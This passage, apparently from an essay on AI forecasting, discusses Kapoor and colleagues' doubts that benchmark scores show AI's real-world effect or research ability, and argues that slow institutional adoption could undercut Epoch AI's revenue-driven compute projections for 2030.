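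Kapoor and colleagues also agree with forecasters of rapid progress on several points. They consider AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They accept that institutions can change, and ask, for example, whether computer simulations or new rules could make drug testing faster. Their argument is therefore compatible with a steep rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they question whether a model's effect on the world can be inferred from its score.

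Current test scores may not show how well AI can do AI research. Most tests of automated research use tasks with results that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The successes in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 don't refute this, because those results are also easy to check: a computer can verify a formal proof or count the moves in a game. But models have also improved at professional work that is harder to check, as OpenAI's GDPval test shows, so they may still improve at open-ended work despite the gap.

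Institutions can also affect capability, because their spending on AI helps pay for compute. Epoch AI's projection for 2030 depends on laboratories' revenue continuing to grow about threefold a year. If hospitals, banks and law firms take a decade to reorganise around AI, spending on it may grow too slowly to sustain that rate. The forecast of inputs would then be wrong even if every chip factory and power station could be built on time. Moravec's first forecast failed for a similar reason, because he calculated what an Apollo-sized programme could buy, but nobody was willing to fund one.
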